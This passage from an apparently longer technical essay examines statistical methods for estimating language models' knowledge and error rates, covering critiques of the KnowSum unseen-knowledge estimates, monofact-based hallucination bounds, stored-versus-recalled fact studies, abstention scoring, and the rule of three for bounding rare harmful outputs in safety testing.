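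Some of those totals can't be right. Li and colleagues also counted anatomical diseases, the subset of diseases that affect a specific part of the body. For Mistral 7B, the ninth model, they estimate 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 diseases altogether. For Qwen2.5 7B, they forecast 95 undiscovered anatomical diseases but no undiscovered diseases overall. DeepSeek-V3's theorem total has the same fault, because it fell when the rule for accepting names became looser.

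### Why the forecast levels off

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimated totals stop growing at about t = 80. The formula levels off regardless of what the model knows, so the plateau doesn't show that little of the model's knowledge remains unseen.

The smoothed forecast multiplies each frequency count by a weight that depends on t and on k, the number of coin tosses in the smoothing. As t grows, these weights approach fixed values, and the forecast approaches

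k × f1 − C(k,2) × f2 + C(k,3) × f3 − …

which doesn't contain t at all. With k = 2 it is 2f1 − f2, the second-order jackknife. KnowSum with k = 8 and t = 100 is therefore close to an eighth-order jackknife. It would level off even for a model that could name new theorems forever.

Li and colleagues tried k = 6, 8 and 10, and kept the value that did best on held-out data. At t = 100 the choice matters a lot, as the invented sample of 1,000 failures shows:

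| k | Weight of a singleton | Of a doubleton | Of a kind seen three times | Of a kind seen four times | Forecast of new kinds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.8 | −14.3 | 19.0 | −14.2 | 80 | 72 |
| 8 | 7.7 | −26.4 | 52.4 | −65.2 | 130 | 214 |
| 10 | 9.5 | −41.8 | 110.6 | −192.4 | 366 | 620 |

The standard deviations come from Eriksson's formula and leave out bias. KnowSum's samples are much larger than this one, but the weights are the same. Li and colleagues used k = 8 for the theorem counts of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose estimated totals differ by 125. Just five theorems named exactly four times would give one of these totals a standard deviation of about 146, so the reversal between the two models could easily be due to chance.

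The theory doesn't support a forecast this far out either. The natural logarithm of 600,000 answers is only about 13, so t = 100 is far beyond the log n limit. The factor n^(−1/t) in the error bound from Orlitsky and colleagues is still 0.88 here, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. In a talk in August 2025, Li and colleagues described the smoothed forecast as optimal when k is set adaptively, but this means only that no other method has a much better worst case, and at t = 100 every method's worst case is bad. The rule from Orlitsky and colleagues would also set k to 13, a value that was not tried.

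### Shares that follow from the tuning parameter

The effect of k is clearest in a test on biomedical questions. Li and colleagues gave each model 340 questions along with the relevant documents, which human indexers had labelled with subject keywords. When a model answered correctly, all the keywords on that question's documents counted as knowledge it had shown. GPT-4o's count was 2,351 keywords out of an estimated total of 19,965, a seen share of 12%.

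Suppose every keyword had turned up exactly once. The forecast would then be the number of keywords observed multiplied by the singleton weight, and the seen share would be

1 / (1 + t × (1 − (t/(t + 1))^k))

whichever model had answered the questions. Calculating this share for t = 100 and comparing it with the published results gives:

| k | Share if every keyword turned up once | Published shares |
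|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.147 | Qwen2.5 7B 0.148, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.149 |
| 8 | 0.116 | GPT-4o 0.118, GPT-3.5 0.118, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.117, LLaMA 3 3B 0.116, DeepSeek-V3 0.116, LLaMA 3 70B 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.095 | Mistral 7B 0.096 |

Eight of the nine published shares, all but LLaMA 3 70B's, are within 0.003 of the calculated value. For those eight, the choice of k almost completely determines the share.

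The choice of k also changes the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash had 2,222 keywords and GPT-3.5 had 1,850, but Gemini's estimated total is lower, at 14,898 against 15,733. With k = 8 for both models, Gemini's total would be about 19,200.

Held-out data can hardly distinguish the three values of k here. Across the three, the singleton weight ranges from 0.98 to 1.00 at t = 1, from 2.5 to 2.8 at t = 3, and from 5.8 to 9.5 at t = 100. A sample made up entirely of singletons contains no sign that discovery is slowing down, so a hundred times as many questions might reveal nearly a hundred times as many new keywords. The true seen share could then be as low as 1%.

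A similar doubt applies to a test of variety, in which models described uses for language models or invented dream jobs for them. For seven models, the seen share was between 21% and 24% on both tasks, although the number of different dream jobs ranged from 131 to 770. Li and colleagues suggest that models all tend to express only a modest part of what they could say. But they used k = 6 throughout, and for a fixed k, any two samples with the same proportions of singletons, doubletons and so on get the same share. The shares may be close only because these proportions were similar across models.

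### Knowledge or variety

The estimated total is 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,331 for the much smaller LLaMA 3 3B, and 1,706 for LLaMA 3 70B. These figures are unlikely to reflect how much mathematics the models know.

Claude's most frequent theorem appeared 5,008 times and three others appeared 4,994 times each, which suggests that Li and colleagues queried it about 5,000 times, not 30,000, and that it gave nearly the same list each time. Gemini named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times in 30,000 lists, and LLaMA 3 70B named it 18,214 times. Varied lists raise a model's estimate because they contain more distinct theorems and more theorems that appear only once. A model that repeats the same 20 theorems therefore gets a low estimate, even if it could explain many more.

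KnowSum therefore measures how much variety one prompt draws out of a model. This is useful to someone who wants a model to suggest ideas, but it is a poor measure of latent knowledge, meaning what the model has stored whether or not a given prompt brings it out. Li and colleagues themselves point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

### What repeated generation can reach

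Whether generating more would eventually reveal the rest of what the model knows depends on which outputs the prompt makes possible. *NOVA* gives a simplified theory of systems that generate candidates, verify them, keep the successes and retrain on them. KnowSum's procedure is similar but leaves out the retraining.

One of its results is an exploration barrier. If a system never produces some valid item and retraining adds nothing outside its current range, it will never find that item. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the items out of reach are those too improbable to appear within the budget. Retraining can make an undiscovered item exponentially less likely, so that it may never turn up, if each round rewards the items already accepted and nothing pulls the model back towards its original distribution. Human guidance can widen the range, and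 for KnowSum the simplest guidance is a different prompt.

Even within the barrier, new items take more and more attempts to find. Suppose the probability of the j-th most common valid item is proportional to j^(−α), where α is above 1 (this α is the reciprocal of the one in Favaro and Naulet's forecast). Finding D different items then takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α. With α = 2, finding ten times as many theorems would take a hundred times as many attempts.

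The verifier must also improve as new finds become rarer. If one answer in 10,000 is a genuine new theorem and one in ten is invalid, a verifier that wrongly accepts one invalid answer in 1,000 lets in as many false finds as real ones. KnowSum's verifier, for example, wrongly accepted "List of Theorems", Mistral 7B's third most frequent "theorem", because it matched an entry in a reference source. An error repeated this often adds only one theorem to the count, but a false match that occurs once adds a singleton, which adds about eight more theorems to the forecast when k = 8.

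In their talk, Li and colleagues listed extracting the estimated items as an open problem. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) avoids estimating unseen items by having a model write an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles from memory. Fact-checkers then examine a sample of the articles claim by claim. This method draws out far more knowledge than repeating one prompt, and people can read and check what it finds. But it still leaves out whatever the model knows but didn't write.

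### Asking from a known list

Theorems can be tested more directly. The reference sources that Li and colleagues used held 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name, so no model's total under the strict rule could exceed that number. A tester could pick 500 of these entries at random and ask the model to state each theorem. If the grading were accurate, the share it stated correctly would be within about 4 percentage points, or about 100 theorems, of its share for the full list, at 95% confidence. This estimate requires no assumption about the tail.

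This method is likely to give a very different answer, because models are worse at listing things than at recognising them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all those that fitted. Both tasks were scored by F1, which combines the share of fitting words that a model picked with the share of its picks that fitted. A perfect score is 1. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the judging score rose from 0.60 for the smallest to 0.77 for the largest, and the listing score rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

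The models could see every candidate word, so forgetting can't explain the gap. They scored about 0.99 when Chen and colleagues asked them to write the rule as a computer program. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and GPT-5.1's gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01 when it was allowed to reason. KnowSum prompted the models to give only names and keep their replies concise.

Listing ability may also be a poor guide to which model knows more. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models for complete sets, such as the 88 constellations, and also asked multiple-choice questions that depended on the same sets. F1 scores for the lists ranged from 5 to 37 out of 100. Mistral Small 24B scored 33 for listing but answered 20% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 12 for listing and answered 44% correctly. Across individual questions, listing scores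 and correct answers had almost no correlation. The questions also required counting and comparing, so a wrong answer didn't always mean missing knowledge.

Direct questions can miss knowledge too. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer doesn't appear in the frequency counts, so no estimator based on them can distinguish it from an answer the model doesn't have.

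Any count of the facts a model knows also depends on what counts as knowing one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogues, and counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 sampled answers was right. The count also depends on how the question is worded. Tao et al. (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that prompts that let a model say it is unsure can suppress correct answers, because they discourage low-confidence answers.

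In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. They gave 13 models ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight answers per task. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied the missing detail after reading the passage that led up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly. Two of these questions reversed the fact, asking, for example, which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

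GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The preceding passage may also have helped a model guess. But with reasoning, the reasoning models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't stored, which suggests that the distinction between stored and unstored facts is real.

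The difference was greatest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63% of those from the obscure ones. The model may therefore be able to state a theorem when asked for it by name, even if that theorem never turns up in 30,000 lists.

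## Estimating which facts were too rare in training to be known

Models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored, but they cannot recall a fact that the training text never stated. We can estimate how common this is by applying the Good–Turing estimate f1/n to the training data, where n is the number of examples that state a fact and f1 is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them. This ratio is called the monofact rate.

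Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. The monofact rate is then 20%, and one more birthday statement from the same sources would have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the corpus never gives. The rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements cover 5 million people, the corpus gives birthdays for 25 million people, and 80% of them appear once.

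### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the monofact rate to derive a lower bound on how often a model makes false statements. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can reveal. A birthday is arbitrary, but the sum of two numbers is not, and the theory gives no reason why a model should get sums wrong. With probability at least 1 − γ, the share of false statements in the model's output is at least

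monofact rate − miscalibration − 3R/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

where n is the number of training documents and R is the ratio of true statements to false ones. The last term is negligible for large corpora. With 100 million documents and 95% confidence, it is 0.05 percentage points.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, this probability equals the average probability of those statements in the source of the training text. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and these averages, so it lies between 0 and 1. A calibrated model may know very little, since a model that produced every possible statement equally often would be perfectly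 calibrated and almost always wrong.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, and each contains at most one fact of the type in question.
- Every statement in the training data is true.
- There are far more false statements than true ones.
- Given the training data, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

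Real training data contain errors, which would probably make a model's output worse. But Kalai and Vempala concede that other departures from the ideal, such as several facts in one document, could reduce hallucination. The fourth assumption is the most demanding. Kalai and Vempala prove a version in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the term 3R/γ by r.

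Birthdays fit this first theorem poorly. Once the text has given Ana's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false for her, while every date remains possible for someone the text never mentioned. R is also too large, because there is one true date for every 364 false ones. At 95% confidence, that makes 3R/γ 16.5 points, which cancels most of a monofact rate of 20%. The theorem works better for statements with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day.

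### Birthdays as questions

Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions, which handles birthdays well. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. With a monofact rate of 20%, the argument runs as follows:

1. About 20% of questions drawn from the same source as the training data concern people whose birthday the training text never gave.
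2. The text contains no clue to these birthdays, so all 365 dates are equally likely.
3. In the training text, an answer to such a question is normally a date. A calibrated model imitates the text, so it answers with a date too.
4. The date is right one time in 365, so the model is wrong on about 19.9% of all questions.

These errors concern people missing from the training text. The argument would hold even if the model had memorised every birthday in the corpus, including the 20 million that appear once. It uses the monofacts only to estimate how many birthdays are missing.

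The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability for N training examples, is

error rate ≥ monofact rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

With no miscalibration, a monofact rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18.0% with 100 million examples and at least 7.7% with one million. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate with 100 million examples would be at most about 20.1%, so the 18.0% bound could not be much higher. The 20% monofact rate is their illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus.

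They derive this result from a general link between producing answers and judging them. Imagine a yes/no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. To use a language model as the judge, we accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

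For an unknown birthday, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the true ones, and is wrong on half the test. Doubling that 50% and subtracting 2/364 for the two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") gives a model error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. The same inequality covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as those of a model too simple to count the letters in a word.

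### Why the bound concerns base models

Kalai and colleagues show why a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict text, tends to have the kind of calibration they need. Their measure of miscalibration compares the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model with their total probability in the training text. If the two differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce the difference.

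Later training has other aims and need not preserve calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A system can also avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it abstains far more often than abstentions appear in the training text.

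Poor calibration alone doesn't help. A model that answered "1 January" whenever it didn't know a birthday would be badly calibrated, so the bound would guarantee nothing, yet 364 out of 365 of these answers would be wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, therefore replace calibration with a simpler quantity. The innovation rate is the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. If at most K statements are true and U statements are absent from the data, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

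share of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γU))

If there are a million absent statements for every true one, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This bound assumes that absent statements are equally likely to be true, but it doesn't require calibration or assume that they have equal expected frequencies. More training data doesn't weaken it, whereas Kalai and Vempala's own bound without the equal-frequency assumption becomes useless for large corpora.

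The result is much less useful when converted into a bound based on missing mass, because the conversion divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 20% would guarantee only a hallucination rate of at least 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. In practice, the innovation rate has to come from the model's own output.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained simple models that choose each word based on the previous one to six words, then compared the share of outputs that were new with the share that failed a judge's test. The two shares were close whether the judge was a human or one of four language models. But the judges decided whether the text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment mostly measured how often these models produced garbled text. A modern model rarely repeats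 a training sentence word for word, and most of its new sentences are not false, so its innovation rate would have to be based on new facts instead of new sentences.

### Experiments that set the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled the monofact rate by setting how often each fact appeared in the training data. In their first experiments, each fact was a film record with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 records, then had each model generate another 10,000. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

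The hallucination rate was only about half the monofact rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate and lowered the bound, but the monofact rate alone was a poor estimate of the hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns report that the relation between the two rates varied considerably with the kind of model and the data.

They then raised miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by counting the word pairs from 312 of the 5,000 training records twice. This made the model overconfident about those records and halved hallucination in some cases. When they counted the word pairs from all the records twice, hallucination did not fall, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

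They also fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates led to less hallucination and faster learning. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained the smallest model, T5-Small, normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Errors on direct questions stayed near their earlier level, whereas ordinary training would have kept slowly reducing them.

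The best time to repeat examples depended on the model. Late repetition reduced hallucination in the two T5 models but increased it in the two GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced it by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and made no lasting difference in the T5 models. Repeating examples at both stages helped little or not at all. Miscalibration therefore allows a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. Repetition also doesn't teach the model missing facts. Miao and Kearns think it works by making the model return to facts it has already learned well, and warn that the model may generate the repeated facts too often.

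### When new statements can be true

If every new statement is almost certainly false, a model can never discover anything. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. It adds a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. A model that draws on this frontier should produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for every false candidate, or hallucination. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should make one discovery per hallucination.

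They tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. Here a monofact was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and a proposed formula counted as a discovery if it exactly matched one that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries across training sets with rates from 0% to 100%. The same happened when the models proposed small changes to DNA sequences.

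Training sets with more monofacts usually also contain more distinct combinations of elements, which could explain the result. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that all used the same 5,000 combinations and varied only how many of them appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. When the team trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, miscalibration grew with the monofact rate and discoveries no longer increased with it, as their theory predicts.

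For held-out materials from the November 2024 copy, discoveries and hallucinations both rose with the monofact rate. Developers who reduce hallucination by discouraging new statements may therefore also lose discoveries. But more hallucination doesn't always bring wider coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers a different theoretical setting, where an algorithm must generate strings from an unknown language. It describes collections of languages for which the algorithm can cover only a vanishing share of the valid strings, however much hallucination is permitted.

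These experiments provide little evidence about birthdays, because chemistry makes some unseen formulas much more plausible than others, and a text gives no such clues about unseen birthdays.

### How often a model must meet a fact

The theorems cover facts that never appear in the training data, but models also get wrong many facts that appear there a few times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that training adjusts the model for a rare fact only a few times, and that later adjustments for common material often undo the effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining. Knowledge of these facts built up through many small changes and faded unless the facts appeared again.

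The classic evidence comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For each question in a trivia test, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

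Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the number of relevant documents itself affects accuracy, since rare facts might just be harder. They chose trivia questions across the whole range of counts, deleted every relevant document and retrained a smaller model on what remained. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents. Its accuracy fell little on questions that had few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly. People did best on questions with few relevant documents, although they could read the necessary background text.

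Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because Gemini 3 Pro had stored many facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. But page visits don't measure how often a fact appears in training data, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on English Wikipedia, counted the sentences that named both the subject and the object of each fact, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They fitted the probability of a correct answer after x mentions with the curve

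1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

where α is higher for models that learn more from each mention. The curves for the models with the highest and lowest α give these accuracies:

| Mentions in training | Llama, 360 million parameters (α = 0.120) | GPT-2, 209 million parameters (α = 0.084) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 34% | 28% |
| 100 | 49% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 51% |

The curves have no threshold at which a model starts to know a fact. They also fit the most frequent facts poorly. For facts with at least 1,024 mentions, the actual accuracies were 85.4% and 83.4%. The 12% for facts with no counted mention may reflect good guesses, clues from related facts or mentions that the count missed.

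Whether a model knows a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears in training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. After the last one, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 if its training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 36.8% if it had used varied examples. *LMEnt* (2025) also finds that frequency alone doesn't determine what models learn and forget, although they recall frequent facts better.

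How much a model learns from a few mentions also depends on the rest of the corpus. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell correct from incorrect uses of words that had appeared in their training data many times, a few times or once. Scores fell sharply for rare words. But models trained on 100 million words handled a word better than models trained on 10 million, even when it had appeared equally often in both training sets. The study tested words rather than facts, but the result suggests that a rule such as "ten mentions are enough" would not carry over from one model to another.

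### Answers of "I don't know"

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 birthday questions, knows 800 of the dates and has no information about the other 200. If it guesses those 200, it will get about half an answer right on average and about 199 wrong. Its ordinary accuracy score would be 80.05%, compared with 80% if it abstained, so the score slightly favours guessing despite the wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps hallucination persist through later training. In 2025 they examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts.

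They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question, giving one point for a correct answer, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and giving zero for abstaining. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so in the birthday test the guessing model would score about −995 and the abstaining model 800. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check whether a model adjusts to it. As t rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right.

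A model can also give a less precise answer. *It's All Training* (2026) describes synthetic training text with explicit markers of uncertainty, designed to teach a model to give the right century instead of a wrong date. This works only if the model has learned something about the fact. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, answering "in autumn" would still be wrong about three times in four.

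Abstaining removes false answers but not gaps in knowledge. If the training text lacks the birthdays for 20% of the questions, wrong answers and abstentions together must make up about 19.9% of all responses, whether or not the model is calibrated. For a model that abstains well, the monofact rate therefore predicts how often it will abstain, and it may give almost no false answers. Badhe and colleagues note that later training can also make models abstain on some obscure questions they could have answered.

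### From the theorem to a real corpus

Computing a monofact rate requires deciding which passages state the same fact. As with recorded failures, a program that doesn't match paraphrases finds too many singletons. A program that looks for a fact's two names in the same passage can miss a true monofact, because it also counts passages that mention both names without stating the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents their program had selected, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Such counts can show a trend over several orders of magnitude, but they can't distinguish one mention from two. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that the frequency of a specific fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the data, so it uses invented facts.

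Copied documents distort the rate more severely, because a crawler that stored every page twice would leave no monofacts. Copies might help the model remember what the corpus contains, as repetition did in some of Miao and Kearns's experiments, but they provide no evidence about what is missing. All copies of one obituary should therefore count once in the estimate, even if the developer keeps them for training.

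Facts that a model can infer make the bound too high. A model may guess the country where someone was born from their name, without having read it. If it has read that someone ate lunch at a certain restaurant yesterday, it can infer that they have eaten there at least once. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts from their theorem, but ordinary text mixes them with arbitrary ones, so it's safer to compute a separate monofact rate for each narrow type of fact than a single rate for a whole corpus.

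The monofact rate depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as reference lists, indexes and the author's web page. The monofact rate for titles should be low, so made-up references must have some other cause, such as a model too small to store all the titles.

The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Text mentions famous people far more often than private ones, while users may ask about themselves, their colleagues or their doctor. If many of them do, far more than 20% of the birthdays users ask for could be missing from the training data.

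Retrieval, which lets a model search documents before it answers, weakens the link between training frequency and error. A birthday absent from the training text may appear in the first search result. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made models much less dependent on the number of relevant training documents, although a mild dependence remained. If the search finds nothing, the model must again guess or abstain.

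### What an auditor could compute

The monofact rate is the chance that a randomly chosen statement's fact appears nowhere else in the corpus, so an auditor with access to it can estimate the rate from a sample instead of counting every fact. She could draw 1,000 birthday statements at random and search the whole corpus for other mentions of each birthday. If 200 had none, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 2.5 points. A person could check all 1,000 results to reduce matching errors.

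To turn this into a bound for a base model, she would need to measure miscalibration. If she has access to the model's probabilities, she can measure the version used by Kalai and colleagues by sampling statements from the training data and from the model's output, then comparing the share of each sample to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Miao and Kearns offer a bound that uses only the training sample and the model, but it adds a margin for error of 2.7 points with 200 probability groups and 100,000 statements. She could also estimate the innovation rate by sampling the model's birthday statements and looking each one up in the corpus.

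An auditor can't compute the monofact rate without the corpus, and public text is an uncertain substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five open corpora and found that the counts ranked the questions very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Public counts can therefore help an auditor choose questions about facts that are probably rare in a closed corpus. But most of the trivia questions they compared had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and they left out questions with none, so the comparison doesn't show that corpora agree on which facts appear exactly once.

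She can still test the finished model, as with the list of theorems, by asking it for the birthdays of 1,000 people drawn at random from a reliable register. The share of wrong answers would estimate the model's error rate for everyone on that register to within about 3 percentage points, with no assumptions about calibration or training data. For a deployed model with retrieval and later training, this is better evidence than any bound from the corpus. The monofact rate is more useful before training, when a developer can still add sources for the types of fact the corpus covers poorly.

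## Bounding the rate of a harmful output that tests have rarely or never shown

An auditor who asks a model for 1,000 people's birthdays can expect to count some wrong answers, but a developer who tests whether a model will give usable instructions for making a nerve agent hopes that it never does. The developer already knows what to look for, so there are no kinds to sort or singletons to count. Only the rate is unknown, and finding no harmful outputs in a test is consistent with many different rates.

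### The rule of three

Suppose each trial independently has a probability p of showing the behaviour. The chance that none of n trials shows it is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. When n trials show no cases, statisticians therefore take 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the rate, since any higher rate would give that result less than 5% of the time.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, and applies it to samples of more than 30 patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls the rule very accurate for large n. With 1,000 trials, the rule gives 3/1,000, or 0.3%, and the exact 95% upper limit is 0.2991%.

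| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Events this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 trials could still give 3,000 in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes about three million trials with no harmful answers.

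If the behaviour appears once, the limit rises to 4.7/n, and if it appears twice, to 6.3/n. Testers who track several behaviours also need higher limits. Williams and colleagues, for example, replay real conversations to unreleased models and track 20 named misbehaviours. If none of the 20 appeared, the limit of 3/n would hold with 95% confidence for each one separately, but each limit would have to be about 6/n for 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once.

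The limit can be a poor estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators recommend the rule for assigning a frequency to side effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale. The result depends only on the number of patients in the trials, so it can be higher than the true frequency. If the last version of a model misbehaved once in a million conversations and the new version is clean in 1,000 trials, one in a million is probably a better guess than 0.3%. But the trials alone can't support that guess, which assumes that the two versions are alike.

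### Asking the same question again

A clean trial with one answer per query can't distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of 1% from one that never produces the behaviour. Repeated answers can. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first took one answer to each request, choosing the most likely next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at random:

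| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries. Many of the requests counted in the 74% may therefore have very low rates, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies. Resampling can still change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few answers per request, but to more requests when there were 1,000 answers for each.

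Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the right-hand column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm even if none had. Olmo gave flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests, which suggests that the problem was smaller than this. If the judge was equally error-prone with both models, false flags can explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

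Current models also fail intermittently on harmless questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times. They then calculated the chance that four answers to each question in a family, 16 in all, would all be right. If a model gets five of six answers to a question right, four picked at random from the six are all right only a third of the time.

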